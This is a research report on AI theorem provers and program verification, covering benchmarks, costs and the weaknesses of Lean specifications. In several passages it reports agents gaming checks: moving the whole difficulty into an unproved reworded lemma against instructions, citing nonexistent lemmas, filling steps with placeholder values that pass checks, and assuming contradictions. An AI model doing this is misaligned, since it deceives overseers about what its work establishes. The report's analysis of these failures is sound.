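The newest models do far better. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 had 54 rejections between them, and the review classed only four as translation errors. Nobody reviewed the translations GPT-5.2 accepted, and the models may have trained on the textbooks, which are public. Even so, the single-attempt success rate rose from about 20% to 83% on the same statements with the same prompt, too large a gain to leave any doubt that translation has improved.

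As translators improve, a larger share of an imperfect judge's rejections are mistakes. Suppose a judge wrongly rejects 10% of good translations and wrongly accepts 10% of bad ones. If 300 of 1,000 translations are bad, the judge rejects 270 bad ones and 70 good ones, so 79% of its rejections are correct. If only 10 are bad, it rejects 9 bad ones and 99 good ones, so just 8% of its rejections are correct. An agent that discarded every translation this judge rejected would lose a tenth of its good ones to catch nine bad ones in a thousand. That might still be worthwhile if one wrong statement could do serious harm.

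### Translating whole papers

A research paper gives a translator many more chances to go wrong, because its proof may need hundreds of intermediate statements. Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *LeanMarathon*, describe a system that keeps all of them in one Lean file, the blueprint. Each lemma in the file has its Lean statement, its wording in ordinary language and a sketch of its proof. People supply the paper and the wording of the target theorems. Agents built on GPT-5.5 then do the rest:

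1. One agent drafts the blueprint and leaves every proof blank.
2. A reviewer, which cannot edit the file, compares each target theorem in Lean with the wording that people supplied.
3. Workers each take a lemma whose dependencies already have proofs. They check its translation, look for cheap counterexamples and then try to prove it. They can't change the Lean statement.
4. A repair agent, which can read the paper, fixes the problems that the reviewer and workers report.

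In June 2026, Zhang, Sun and colleagues reported that LeanMarathon had formalized seven target theorems from two recent papers on problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. It proved 258 lemmas and theorems along the way, and the model usage cost about $1,070. Aristotle, a commercial prover, worked for more than 40 hours on one of the papers and more than 24 on the other, and completed neither.

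The agents caught several targets that were true for the wrong reason. One theorem puts an upper bound on an infinite sum. Lean assigns the value zero to a sum that doesn't converge, so the first version of the theorem held even for divergent sums. The repair agent fixed this by adding the assumption of convergence. In the largest of the three runs, the repair agent classified 26 of 32 defects as departures from a sound proof and six as gaps in the paper. In another run, a worker found a gap in a published proof, and the repair agent closed it.

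The repair agent in LeanMarathon needed access to the paper. In an earlier version, it saw only the blueprint and responded to failures by inventing machinery that the paper never used. After twelve days, that version had proved none of its four targets. It also had a faulty rule that let workers give up on long proofs, so the lack of access to the paper may not explain the whole failure.

LeanMarathon's attempt to formalize OpenAI's disproof of Erdős's unit-distance conjecture also failed, because Mathlib lacks most of the algebraic number theory that the disproof uses. LeanMarathon represented a number field by a dummy record and filled in the key step with placeholder values. The result passed the automatic checks, but the run stalled when later steps needed properties of actual number fields. If the target theorem had depended only on the dummy, the run might have finished with a worthless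 proof.

The sphere packing project began with much more human preparation. In March 2024, Sidharth Hariharan and Maryna Viazovska set out to formalize, in Lean, Viazovska's 2016 solution to the eight-dimensional problem. Their team wrote the definitions, the main statement, a detailed blueprint and about 20,000 lines of Lean. In February 2026, Gauss, an AI agent from the company Math, Inc., proved the rest in five days. According to Math, Inc.'s *Completing the formal proof of higher-dimensional sphere packing* (2026), the team had expected to need another six months.

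Gauss filled some gaps in Mathlib. Viazovska's proof integrates functions along paths in the complex plane and then deforms the paths. Mathlib had the necessary theorem only for rectangles, so the human team had chosen rectangular paths wherever it could. Gauss proved the harder cases. The team then had a lot to tidy up, because Gauss had proved facts such as 4 = 2 + 2 as separate results and written some proofs hundreds of lines long.

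Auguste Poiroux of Math, Inc. told Scientific American (*What happens when AI starts checking mathematicians' work*) that the company gave Gauss only the paper for the proof in 24 dimensions. Gauss took two weeks and brought the total for both dimensions to about 200,000 lines. This shows that an agent can work without a human blueprint, though Gauss could presumably reuse the human definition of a packing and much of the theory from the first proof. Poiroux also said that Lean still lacks the building blocks for many areas of mathematics.

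### What Mathlib cannot yet express

Browning and colleagues measured how far Mathlib is from current research. They rated how hard it would be to state in Lean the main theorem of each of the 207 papers that the *Annals* published from 2020 to mid-2026. Only 40 needed no new definitions, and 30 needed definitions that would be major research projects in themselves. The team stated results from 8 of the 13 papers in combinatorics but none of the 16 on topological and Lie groups. Results in whole subjects, such as symplectic and Riemannian geometry, are often "essentially impossible to even state right now".

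StochBench provides the clearest measurement of how missing definitions affect a prover. It has 450 graduate-level targets about random processes such as Markov chains, queues and Brownian motion. Of these, 114 are direct, meaning that they use definitions from Mathlib or from the benchmark's shared files. The other 336 are abstracted, meaning that they involve objects Mathlib does not define and assume the relevant properties instead. For example, a target about a queue might introduce an arbitrary process and assume that it behaves like the length of a queue.

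Ganguly and colleagues report that EUREKA proved 111 of the 114 direct targets and 243 of the 336 abstracted ones, so it failed on 2.6% of the direct targets and 27.7% of the abstracted ones. They conclude that missing definitions probably account for most of the gap.

This could happen in two ways. The list of assumed properties might leave out one that the proof needs, in which case no proof exists. Or the list might be complete, but the prover has to derive all the basic facts about the object that Mathlib would normally supply as theorems.

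But the abstracted targets may simply be harder. Mathlib's contributors tend to define basic objects first, so theorems about missing objects are likely to be more advanced. Ganguly and colleagues don't compare direct and abstracted targets of equal difficulty, and the other evidence is mixed:

- They spent an hour trying to refute each unsolved target and succeeded with only two. They regard this as consistent with the rest being correct and hard to prove. It is weak evidence, because a refutation may require the prover to construct an unusual object that satisfies all the assumptions.
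- Restarts rescued about 98% of EUREKA's first-run failures on PutnamBench but only about a third of those on StochBench. This would make sense if many of the remaining targets had no proof, but also if they were much harder.
- In the *Annals* collection, AI systems had proved 28 of the 36 theorems that needed no new definitions by October 2026. They had also proved all 11 theorems in the next category, which needed a little more groundwork, and one of three in the category after that. Theorems that are harder to state are therefore not always harder to prove once people have supplied the definitions.

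The *Annals* results somewhat support Ganguly and colleagues' explanation, but they come from a small sample in other fields. Missing definitions probably cause some of the 93 failures, but the data can't show whether they cause most. A direct test would be to define the missing objects properly, restate the same theorems and run EUREKA again.

Each of the 243 successes proves only that a conclusion holds for any object with the assumed properties. To apply the theorem to an actual queue, someone still has to define the queue and prove that it has those properties. If the assumptions contradict each other, no such object exists and the theorem is vacuously true.

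### Where someone has to say what was meant

Stronger models are already reducing plain translation errors and can help fill gaps in Mathlib, as Gauss did. Browning and colleagues mention Tau Ceti, an AI-managed library of definitions, as a way to state more theorems, but insist every definition would need careful review.

Some problems come from the original claim. In seven of the 50 *Annals* papers, the published theorem was false as written because it left out an assumption, usually a trivial one. One inequality fails when a quantity equals 1, because its logarithm is then zero. A literal translation of such a theorem is also false, and any repair is a guess about what the mathematicians meant. Other papers relied on unstated conventions. A "solution" of a differential equation may be a smooth function or one of several weaker objects, and the paper didn't always make clear which. When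 Browning and colleagues were unsure, they asked the papers' authors.

A stronger model will often guess such conventions correctly because its training data includes many papers that use them. But an agent's operators may have no conventions to guess. They may ask for an action that doesn't disrupt a service without having decided whether a one-minute outage counts. A model can still help by writing out the possible formal versions and finding a case where they give different results. For the expression *n*² − 4*n* + 3, it could show that one version gives −1 at *n* = 2 and the other gives 3, so that a person can choose the intended one.

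## How many open conjectures AI can settle, and at what cost

In most of the tests described so far, somebody had proved every statement before a machine tried it. An agent has no such assurance about a target theorem, so open conjectures come closer to its situation. Nobody has yet proved or refuted them, so each may be true, false or impossible to settle from the axioms, and a prover has to work out which. Their solutions can't be in a model's training data, and no competition organizer has made sure that a short proof exists.

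The results depend heavily on which conjectures people choose. In the summer of 2026, a language model with a few simple tools settled 30% of 492 minor conjectures for at most $50 each. On 68 hard ones, the best model settled 3% for at most $300 each.

### Why a list of solved problems gives no proof rate

Calculating a proof rate requires counting failures as well as successes, but announcements rarely include the number of failures. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* presented ten new results. Willison (2026) pointed out that the company put the cost of each below $2,000 but did not disclose how often it had spent that much without getting a result. The blogger thezvi's *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems* quotes Noam Brown of OpenAI as saying that the company had tried other major problems without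 success, though it had not spent a lot on each.

The published list doesn't show how many problems OpenAI tried. If it tried 20, its success rate was 50% and each result cost up to $4,000, including failed attempts. If it tried 1,000, the rate was 1% and each result cost up to $200,000.

The mathematician Paul Erdős's problems have become an informal test of AI, and they show the same bias. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) counts 1,217 problems, of which 652 were still unsolved at the time. Some are central to whole subjects, while others had attracted so little attention that a modest effort was enough to solve them. In January 2026, The Decoder reported on a database that tracked failed attempts as well as successes. AI had succeeded on 1% to 2% of the problems, mostly the easier ones.

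In *FRONTIERMATH ERDŐS*, Adamczewski and Bloom add that outsiders seldom know how much a mathematician steered the model. To measure a success rate, researchers have to fix the problems in advance, let the system work alone within a known budget, and report every outcome.

### AlphaProof Nexus

Tsoukalas, Kovsharov and colleagues (2026), in *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search*, ran the first large test of this kind. Their system, Google DeepMind's AlphaProof Nexus, connects the general model Gemini 3.1 Pro to Lean. It comes in four versions:

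- Agent A runs several copies of the model independently. Each copy edits a Lean file and corrects it using Lean's errors. At the end of a session it leaves notes in the file for the next one.
- Agent B can also send a missing step to AlphaProof, which returns a proof, a disproof or a failure.
- Agent C keeps a shared pool of unfinished proofs, from which the copies pick promising ones to improve. Lean can't score an unfinished proof, so a cheaper model ranks them by plausibility, clarity and novelty.
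- Agent D has both the pool and AlphaProof.

The team ran Agent D on all 353 Erdős statements then available in Formal Conjectures, a public collection of open problems in Lean, and ended each search after 3,000 sessions. It solved nine, or 2.5%, at a few hundred dollars each. That price excludes the 344 failed attempts, and Tsoukalas and colleagues say that finding the tractable problems was a large expense in itself. If every attempt had cost $300, the total would be nearly $12,000 per solved statement.

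Adamczewski and Bloom trace the nine statements to seven Erdős problems and count four as clearly resolved. Whether a fifth is resolved depends on how one reads the word "density". The other two remain open, since the agent settled only a variant or some of the parts.

Tsoukalas and colleagues then tried the simpler agents on the nine statements. Agent A solved all of them, given 100 attempts at each. Agent D cost between half and a fifth as much as A on two of the harder problems, but about twice as much on the rest. AlphaProof on its own solved none, and neither did Agent A with smaller Gemini models, so the strength of the language model mattered more than the system built around it. The comparison slightly favors Agent D because it excludes any problem that A could solve but D could not.

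When Agent D failed, it often moved the whole difficulty into one unproved lemma that slightly reworded the theorem, even when its instructions forbade this. It also relied on nonexistent lemmas that it described as established results. An agent deciding whether to keep paying for a search therefore can't put much trust in how complete the current draft looks.

The team also ran Agent D on 492 conjectures from the Online Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences (OEIS), a public database where contributors record conjectures about the sequences. Gemini translated the conjectures into Lean. To catch bad translations, the agent first had to prove that the formal definition gave the correct first few terms of the sequence. The agent settled 44 conjectures, or 9%, and people checked that the Lean statements of all 44 were correct.

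### OEIS Open

Three months later, Adamczewski (2026) gave the same 492 statements to ordinary language models in *OEIS OPEN*. Adamczewski works at Epoch AI, a research group that measures AI progress. His agent was one model in a loop with a command line, a text editor and a readout of its remaining budget. It had Lean, Mathlib and computer algebra software but no internet access, and it could submit a proof of the conjecture or its negation. He gave some models all 492 conjectures with a limit of $50 each, and gave a larger group of models a random 100 with a limit of $200 each.

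| System | Settled, all 492 | Settled, random 100 | Average cost of a success on the 492 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaProof Nexus | 9% | – | about $10 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 22% | 29% | $9 |
| GPT-5.5 | 26% | 36–41% | $6 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 30% | 36–41% | $10 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | – | 43% | – |
| Claude Fable 5 | – | 44% | – |

The ranges cover three versions of the agent. One could search 476,000 mathematics papers, and another could delegate work to helpers, keep a memory between steps and maintain a to-do list. Neither addition improved the results. The papers may have been of little use because little has been published about most of these conjectures. For 47% of them, the sequence's OEIS entry lists no links or references.

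The average cost of a success is misleading here too, because an agent would also have to pay for its failed searches. Claude Opus 4.8 settled 147 conjectures at about $10 each and failed on 345. If every failure used up its $50, the run cost about $18,700, or $127 per settled conjecture.

Claude Opus 4.8 used a far simpler design than AlphaProof Nexus and settled more than three times as many conjectures, probably in part because it is about three months newer than Nexus's Gemini model. Nobody reviewed its 147 statements the way people reviewed Nexus's 44, so faulty translations may also explain some of the difference. When Adamczewski rechecked the proofs with Comparator, the total fell from 147 to 144.

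A model released that spring could therefore prove or disprove at least 103 of the 448 statements that AlphaProof Nexus had failed to settle. AlphaProof Nexus failed on those statements because its search was inadequate, not because the axioms were insufficient to settle them.

### Proofs and disproofs

Roughly half of the settled conjectures were false. In one run on the random 100, a model settled 41, proving 23 and disproving 18. The other runs of the three older models had similar proportions of proofs and disproofs.

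Many disproofs came from counterexamples beyond the range anyone had searched. In 2013 Zhi-Wei Sun conjectured a bound on a sequence built from the numbers 2^*k* − *k*. The bound fails at the 550,172nd term, and finding and certifying this counterexample cost $56.

Other disproofs needed an argument. One, which cost $4, refuted a 2025 conjecture by A. Chironov that there are 150 evenly spaced numbers, with a gap *d* of at most 2,025, such that the prime factors of each number all end in the same digit. Take two primes that end in different digits and have a product of at most 150, such as 11 and 13. If neither divides *d*, one of the 150 numbers must be a multiple of both, which the conjecture rules out. So *d* has to be divisible by at least one prime from every such pair. It must therefore be a multiple of 2, 3, 5 and 7 and of either 11 or 13, and the smallest such number is 2,310, which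 is over the limit of 2,025.

Proofs tended to cost more than disproofs. Adamczewski lists the conjectures that were most expensive to settle with Claude Opus 4.8 or Claude Fable 5. Eight of the top ten were proved, including the five that cost more than $85.

An agent can act only on a proof, so the share of conjectures settled, which includes disproofs, overstates what it could use. False conjectures don't belong in the provability gap, because the agent loses nothing by not taking an action that is worse than the fallback. In the run that settled 41 of 100 conjectures, the model proved 23 and disproved 18. It therefore proved 28% of the 82 conjectures that weren't disproved. The share of true conjectures it proved is higher if any of the 59 unsettled ones are false.

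### What a larger budget buys

Adamczewski recorded how much each run had spent when it found its proof, which shows how many conjectures a smaller budget would have settled. The share rose by about ten percentage points for every tenfold increase in spending, with no clear plateau. Starting from Claude Fable 5's 44% at $200, this gives a rule:

share settled = 44% + 10 points × log₁₀(budget / $200)

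The rule can also be used to estimate what each additional success would cost. Suppose that failed searches use their whole budget and that successes arrive at the steady rate the rule implies. For 100 conjectures:

| Budget per conjecture | Share settled | Extra spending on 100 conjectures | Cost per additional success |
|---|---|---|---|
| $200 | 44% | – | – |
| $2,000 | 54% | about $89,000 | about $8,900 |
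| $20,000 | 64% | about $706,000 | about $71,000 |

Most of the extra money goes to searches that still fail. Raising the budget per conjecture from $200 to $2,000, for example, adds $1,800 of spending on each of 46 conjectures without settling any of them.

These numbers illustrate the rule and are not a forecast. The data stop at $200, a hundredth of the largest budget in the table. The slope is a rough average over several models, and the 44% has a standard error of about five percentage points because it comes from only 100 conjectures. The models also had information about their budgets, so one given $20,000 might work differently from the start. The line also can't continue forever. It would reach 100% at about $80 million per conjecture, but no budget could settle every conjecture if even one can't be settled from Lean's axioms.

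A better model can raise the score more than a bigger budget can. By this rule, raising the limit from $50 to $200 should add six points. But the best score on the random 100 at $200 was 14 points above the best score on all 492 at $50, and newer models probably account for much of the remaining eight points. The newest models in the comparison date from before September 2026, so the best current models would probably score higher.

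### How people chose the 492 conjectures

The conjectures are not a random sample of open mathematics, or even of the OEIS. Tsoukalas and colleagues started with 2,649 open conjectures, had Gemini pick 500 that were interesting, not famous, and good candidates for automated proof, and then dropped eight for technical reasons. If none of the excluded conjectures were solvable, Claude Opus 4.8's 147 successes would be 5.5% of the original collection. The true figure is presumably higher, because they also told Gemini to exclude trivial conjectures, but nobody has measured it.

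Zhi-Wei Sun proposed 37% of the 492 conjectures. Conjectures by the same author often resemble one another, so a model's success on several of them may depend on whether it finds one method. The four most expensive successes were all congruences modulo prime powers proposed by Peter Bala. The benchmark therefore contains fewer independent tests than conjectures.

Most of the conjectures have probably had little attention. Volunteer editors filter out contrived entries, but a conjecture can sit in the database for years without anybody trying to prove it. Success on such a conjecture shows that the model can do new mathematics by itself, but not that it can do what experts have tried and failed to do. That limitation matters less for an agent than for a mathematician, because nobody will have worked on the agent's target theorems before either.

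Faulty translations raise the rate because they tend to be easier to settle. Neil Sloane, the founder of the OEIS, conjectured that one sequence matches another in a published figure, after a shift. The Lean version defined the second sequence as a copy of the first, so the proof was immediate and cost $3. Checking the first few terms of the original sequence can't catch this kind of mistake. Conjectures about whole numbers are less prone to it than most because they rarely depend on long chains of definitions.

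### Sixty-eight hard problems

FrontierMath Erdős, which Epoch AI released in September 2026, selects problems in the opposite way. Thomas Bloom, the mathematician who runs the catalogue of Erdős problems, picked from it the 68 open conjectures he considered most interesting and difficult. Each had to be worth a paper in a high-level journal if a person solved it. He estimated that AI had previously solved only three to five Erdős problems of this caliber.

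Adamczewski and Bloom gave five models one attempt at each conjecture, with limits of $300 and 72 hours. A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra settled two. The other four models, two older GPT models and two Claude models, settled none. Two of those four, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, had each settled more than 40% of the random OEIS conjectures on a smaller budget. At this rate, a solution costs about $10,000, including the cost of failed attempts.

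They then gave GPT-6 Astra more attempts, many with larger budgets, and it settled three more:

| Erdős problem | Result | Successful attempts | Cost of a success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | disproof | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 74 | disproof | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | proof | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 548 | proof | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | proof | 1 of 3 | $617 |

Problem 1 dates from 1931 and concerns sets of whole numbers in which no two subsets have the same sum. The powers of two {1, 2, 4, 8} form such a set, and {3, 5, 6, 7} is another with a smaller largest number. Erdős conjectured that the largest number in such a set of *n* numbers is always at least some fixed fraction of 2^*n*. GPT-6 Astra proved that it can fall below any fixed fraction of 2^*n* if *n* is large enough.

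All the attempts together cost more than $220,000, about eleven times as much as the benchmark run, and raised the number of settled conjectures from two to five. Ten of the 14 successes were on the two problems that the model solved every time. On 56 of the others, it made 172 completed attempts and never succeeded. The model finds a few problems easy, solves some only by chance, and can't solve most of them on this budget, so a 3% proof rate doesn't mean that each problem has a 3% chance of being proved on the next attempt.

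Time also limits a larger search. The $1,384 disproof of Problem 1 took 84 hours, and at that rate of spending a $20,000 search would take seven weeks unless the agent could run parts of the search in parallel.

The budget has to cover writing the proof in Lean as well as finding the idea. Epoch AI gives the example of OpenAI's disproof of the unit-distance conjecture, which took 18 pages in ordinary mathematical prose but 1.2 million lines in a later Lean version, mainly because the argument uses a deep theorem that Mathlib did not contain. A low success rate on this test could therefore understate how often a model finds the right idea. But an agent that has to submit a formal proof faces the same cost.

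### Whether proof search has stalled

In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 papers on 372 open problems, and this time it also disclosed how many problems it had tried. TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026) reports that the company gave an unreleased model about 4,000 problems. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) counts 63% of the 372 as full solutions and another 27% as solutions of special cases. Lean proofs accompanied 42%. The model therefore fully solved about 6% of the problems it tried, and about 4% had a result with a Lean proof at release.

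Dent (2026) reports in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* that most of the results came from a single prompt to a single agent. According to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, the average result took about three hours of ChatGPT Pro computation. Leech and colleagues very roughly estimate that this computation costs between $100 and $1,000. If failed attempts cost as much as successful ones, the cost per result, including failures, was between about $1,100 and $11,000.

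| Problems | System | Limit per problem | Settled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 353 Erdős statements | AlphaProof Nexus | 3,000 sessions | 2.5% |
| 492 OEIS conjectures | Claude Opus 4.8 | $50 | 30% |
| 100 of those conjectures | Claude Fable 5 | $200 | 44% |
| 68 hard Erdős conjectures | GPT-6 Astra | $300 | 3% |
| about 4,000 open problems | OpenAI's unreleased model | – | 9%, or 6% in full |

Comparing systems on a fixed set of problems is more informative than ranking them by these rows, because the problems differ far more between rows than the models do. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) tracks everyone's solutions to Bloom's 68 conjectures. By 29 October, 17 had been settled, many by OpenAI's October release. So at least 12 of the 63 that GPT-6 Astra had left unsettled had a proof or disproof that better or longer searches found within two months.

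These rates don't cover the most famous proofs of the autumn. OpenAI's strongest October result, that the Riemann zeta function has no zeros with real part above 7/8, did not come from the standard procedure, so the three-hour average does not apply to it. The November proof of the full Riemann hypothesis came from guided work on a single problem that people picked for its fame, so it is better evidence of how quickly AI is improving than of how many conjectures it can settle. In early September, Axios' *AI is changing math* (2026) could report only that an unreleased Claude had improved on decades-old partial results.

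Proof search is still making progress, but it quickly becomes expensive for any one model. Settling another ten percentage points of the OEIS conjectures multiplies the cost per conjecture by ten. So far, new models have lowered these costs, which has brought faster progress than spending more on old models could.

This may or may not continue on the remaining problems, because when a search runs out of money, we can't tell whether a proof would cost more to find or doesn't exist. Three of the 68 conjectures are about how many colors it takes to color the plane so that no two points exactly one unit apart have the same color. The answer is 5, 6 or 7, and the benchmark has one conjecture for each number. The answer might also depend on axioms that mathematicians have not agreed on, in which case no budget would settle all three.

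## Proving that programs meet their specifications

People design programs to work, whereas nobody designs an open conjecture to be true. Because programmers usually have some idea of why their program works, the claim that it works is often true for reasons a prover can find. Programs are also the closest thing to actions that researchers have tested AI provers on, since a program is something a system does and its specification defines what counts as doing it right. When Steinhardt argued in 2013 that an agent would lose little under a proof requirement, his examples came from program analysis.

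By November 2026, one AI prover could complete nearly all the tasks in three program verification benchmarks, at an average cost of ten cents or less per task. Those tasks come with a specification. When AI agents verified larger pieces of software, they left serious defects in places that no specification covered.

### The maximum of a list

This program finds the largest number in a list a[0], …, a[n−1]:

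```
m := a[0]
i := 1
while i < n:
    if a[i] > m then m := a[i]
    i := i + 1
return m
```

Its specification has two parts. The precondition is what must be true of the input, in this case that the list isn't empty (*n* ≥ 1). The postcondition is what must be true of the result: *m* is in the list, and no number in the list is greater than *m*.

A test can check this for one list at a time. A proof for all lists needs a loop invariant, a statement that is true every time the program reaches the top of the loop. Here the invariant is that *i* is between 1 and *n*, that *m* is one of the first *i* numbers, and that none of the first *i* numbers is greater than *m*. The claim about the program then reduces to a few purely mathematical claims, called verification conditions:

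1. Start: if *n* ≥ 1, the invariant holds for *i* = 1 and *m* = a[0].
2. Step: if the invariant holds and *i* < *n*, it still holds after one more pass through the loop.
3. End: if the invariant holds and *i* is no longer less than *n*, the postcondition holds.
4. Termination: *n* − *i* shrinks with every pass and never drops below zero, so the loop stops.
5. Safety: every a[i] that the program reads exists, and *i* + 1 is never too large for the computer to store.

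The step condition has two cases. If a[i] > *m*, the new *m* is a[i], which is in the list, and all the earlier numbers are smaller because they were at most the old *m*. Otherwise *m* stays the same, and a[i] is at most *m*. The end condition holds because *i* is at least *n* and at most *n* when the loop ends, so the first *i* numbers are the whole list.

Software can generate these conditions, but somebody has to find the invariant. Suppose the invariant left out the clause that *m* is one of the first *i* numbers. It would still be true, but it would not guarantee that *m* is in the list. The end condition would therefore fail, and so would the proof attempt, even though the program is correct.

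### A useless program that passes

Now suppose the specification's author forgets to require that the result be in the list. All that remains of the postcondition is that no number in the list is greater than the result. If the numbers are signed 64-bit integers, this program satisfies it:

```
return 9223372036854775807
```

No signed 64-bit integer is larger, so no list can contain a counterexample. The proof is even easier than for the real program, since there is no loop.

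In *AlgoVeri*, Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026) give a similar example for sorting. If the specification requires the output to be in order but not to be a rearrangement of the input, a program can satisfy it by always returning the empty list. To guard against this, they used Lean to confirm, for some of their hardest specifications, that dropping any one clause would allow some unintended behaviour.

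A specification can also be too strong. *VERINA* (Ye, Yan and colleagues, 2025) calls a specification sound if only correct programs satisfy it and complete if every correct program does. For an agent that acts only on proof, an unsound specification lets bad actions through, and an incomplete one widens the provability gap. Incomplete specifications are easier to notice because the prover gets stuck or finds a refutation when a correct program is excluded, and someone may investigate. If the specification is too weak, the prover returns a valid proof, so nobody has a reason to investigate.

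### Three benchmarks and their programs

VERINA consists of 189 standalone Lean programs. Their median length is nine lines, and the longest has 38. One removes the element at position *k* from an array. Its precondition is that *k* is less than the array's length. Its postcondition is that the result is one element shorter, the elements before position *k* are unchanged, and the later ones have each moved one place to the left. In the proof task, the prover receives the program and the specification and has to supply the proof.

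AlgoVeri covers 77 textbook algorithms, including sorting, shortest paths and maximum flow. The system receives only a specification and has to write both the program and the proof. The programs are still short by industrial standards, but many correctness proofs require reasoning about a whole data structure. For example, it is fairly easy to prove that one rotation in a red-black tree keeps the entries in order, but much harder to prove that a complete insertion keeps the entire tree balanced.

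*Neural Theorem Proving for Verification Conditions* (Xu, Luan and colleagues, 2026) presents NTP4VC, a collection of 600 verification conditions. Half come from small model programs and half from real C and C++ code, including parts of the Linux kernel, the Contiki operating system and a drone autopilot. People had already verified all this code with conventional tools, but they had to add many hints for the automatic provers. Contiki's linked-list library needed about 600 lines of annotations, nearly as many as its C code. Xu and colleagues removed three kinds of hint, then selected conditions so that the strongest conventional automation in their toolkit could prove only 22%.

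Each NTP4VC task is therefore one piece of a verification, like the step condition above. The loop invariants were already in place, so the benchmark doesn't test whether a system can find them.

### EUREKA's results

EUREKA, the public service that runs an open-weight model in a loop with Lean, proved 850 of the 866 tasks. Ganguly and colleagues report these results:

| Benchmark | Proved | Proved in the first run | Average cost per task | Median time to a proof | Median lines added |
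|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VERINA | 188 of 189 | 89.4% | $0.06 | 19 min | 77 |
| AlgoVeri | 77 of 77 | 85.7% | $0.09 | 49 min | 206 |
| NTP4VC | 585 of 600 | 92.7% | $0.10 | 27 min | 81 |

The costs include failed runs and total about $76 at list prices for all 866 tasks. The next table shows the earlier scores that Ganguly and colleagues cite for comparison. The general models and the provers trained on mathematics had up to 128 separate attempts per task on the first two benchmarks and up to eight on NTP4VC.

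| System | VERINA | AlgoVeri | NTP4VC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best general model | 19.6% | 18.2% | 1.7% |
| Best prover trained on mathematics | 24.3% | 23.4% | 3.0% |
| Goedel-Code-Prover, trained on program proofs | 68.8% | 62.3% | – |
| Aristotle | 84.7% | – | – |
| EasyProver | 100%, counting refutations | 100% | 98.0% |
| EUREKA | 99.5% | 100% | 97.5% |

Goedel-Code-Prover had an easier task on AlgoVeri, because another model had written the programs for it. The rise on NTP4VC is the most striking. When Xu and colleagues released it in January 2026, the best model proved about 2% of the conditions in a single attempt. Newer models account for some of the rise, and the loop with Lean probably accounts for much of the rest, as it did on PutnamBench.

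Proofs about programs are closer than competition proofs to the routine, many-case arguments that an agent might need. EUREKA's proofs about code used the tactic `cases`, which splits a goal into cases, about 16 times as often as its proofs in mathematics did. Its first run also succeeded more often and cost less on NTP4VC than on PutnamBench.

EUREKA also refuted ten of the statements it couldn't prove, for 26 cents in total. One was the remaining VERINA task, whose specification lacks a necessary precondition. The other nine were NTP4VC conditions, which were all supposed to be provable because the original projects had passed their own verifiers. An error probably arose later, either when Xu and colleagues removed the hints and translated the conditions, or when Ganguly and colleagues moved them to a newer version of Lean. Only six of the 866 tasks ended with neither a proof nor a refutation.

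EUREKA's perfect score on AlgoVeri counts any program that satisfies the specification, even if it doesn't implement the algorithm the task named. Zhao and colleagues check for this by using a language model as a second judge of verified programs. When they tested GPT-5.3 Codex in Lean, 23.4% of its solutions passed Lean's check, but only 11.7% also passed the judge. Some of the models they tested cheated, for instance by assuming a contradiction. EUREKA's checker blocks such cheating. Other models wrote a simpler algorithm, such as a version of union-find (a method for tracking which items belong to the same group) without the step that makes it fast. A slow program is fine if only the answer matters, but if speed matters too, the specification is too weak.

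### Code with machine arithmetic

Lean programs written for a benchmark are cleaner than most software. *Scaling Lean Theorem Proving for Real-World Code Verification* (Ganguly, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2026) introduces AEGIS, a harder test for Amazon's prover EasyProver. An AI agent solved programming puzzles in Rust, a language used for real systems. A conventional tool translated each solution into Lean, and the team kept a translation only if its outputs matched the Rust program's on a set of tests. Another agent then wrote statements about the translated programs for EasyProver to prove.

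The translation makes explicit everything that can go wrong in the machine, such as an addition that overflows or an attempt to read a list position that doesn't exist. In the program for the maximum, the safety condition would become a separate obligation for each operation, and the loop would become a function that passes *m* and *i* from one round to the next.

EasyProver had 30 minutes for each statement and proved 1,054 of 2,000, or 52.7%. The rate was 84.1% for statements about edge cases and 31.0% for explicit contracts. It fell from 66.7% on easy puzzles to 37.6% on hard ones.

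The time limit accounts for some of the failures. EUREKA had proved only 64% of VERINA and 54% of NTP4VC after 30 minutes, but it eventually proved nearly all of both. Some of the 943 unresolved statements may also be false, since an AI wrote them and the team had screened out only those with easy counterexamples. Even so, EUREKA had proved almost everything in the older benchmarks, so those benchmarks overstate how well it would do on ordinary code.

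### Proofs for 123 open-source libraries

Proving the correctness of the seL4 operating-system kernel's 8,700 lines of C took about 20 person-years, according to Kleppmann (2025) in *Prediction*. In October 2026, Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) presented proofs of security properties for 123 existing libraries. Claude wrote the proofs in a joint project with Theorem, a formal-methods company.

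Smith (2026) explains in *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* that the libraries came from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that tests open-source software by fuzzing. A fuzz test is a small program that feeds a library huge numbers of semi-random inputs and checks for crashes, but it can try only a tiny fraction of the possible inputs. Anthropic and Theorem turned existing fuzz tests into specifications, and Claude then proved that the test program would not fail on any input up to a fixed size.

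Such a proof covers much less than the correctness of a library. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) and Anthropic's own account give its limits:

- The proofs cover 239 test programs, about two per library. They don't cover any part of a library that those programs never call.
- The input has to be smaller than 64 MB.
- The test programs run in a single thread, so the proofs don't rule out errors that arise when several threads share memory.
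- The proofs are about code compiled for RISC-V chips, running in a formal model of the chip and of Linux.
- The property is that the program exits normally, without a crash, a memory error or a failed assertion.

A library could satisfy that last property and still give wrong answers. For example, a library that rejected every input without reading it would pass most tests of the property. The property is still valuable because attackers often exploit memory errors to take over a machine. Nearly all software should avoid crashing, so people also don't have to write a separate specification for each library.

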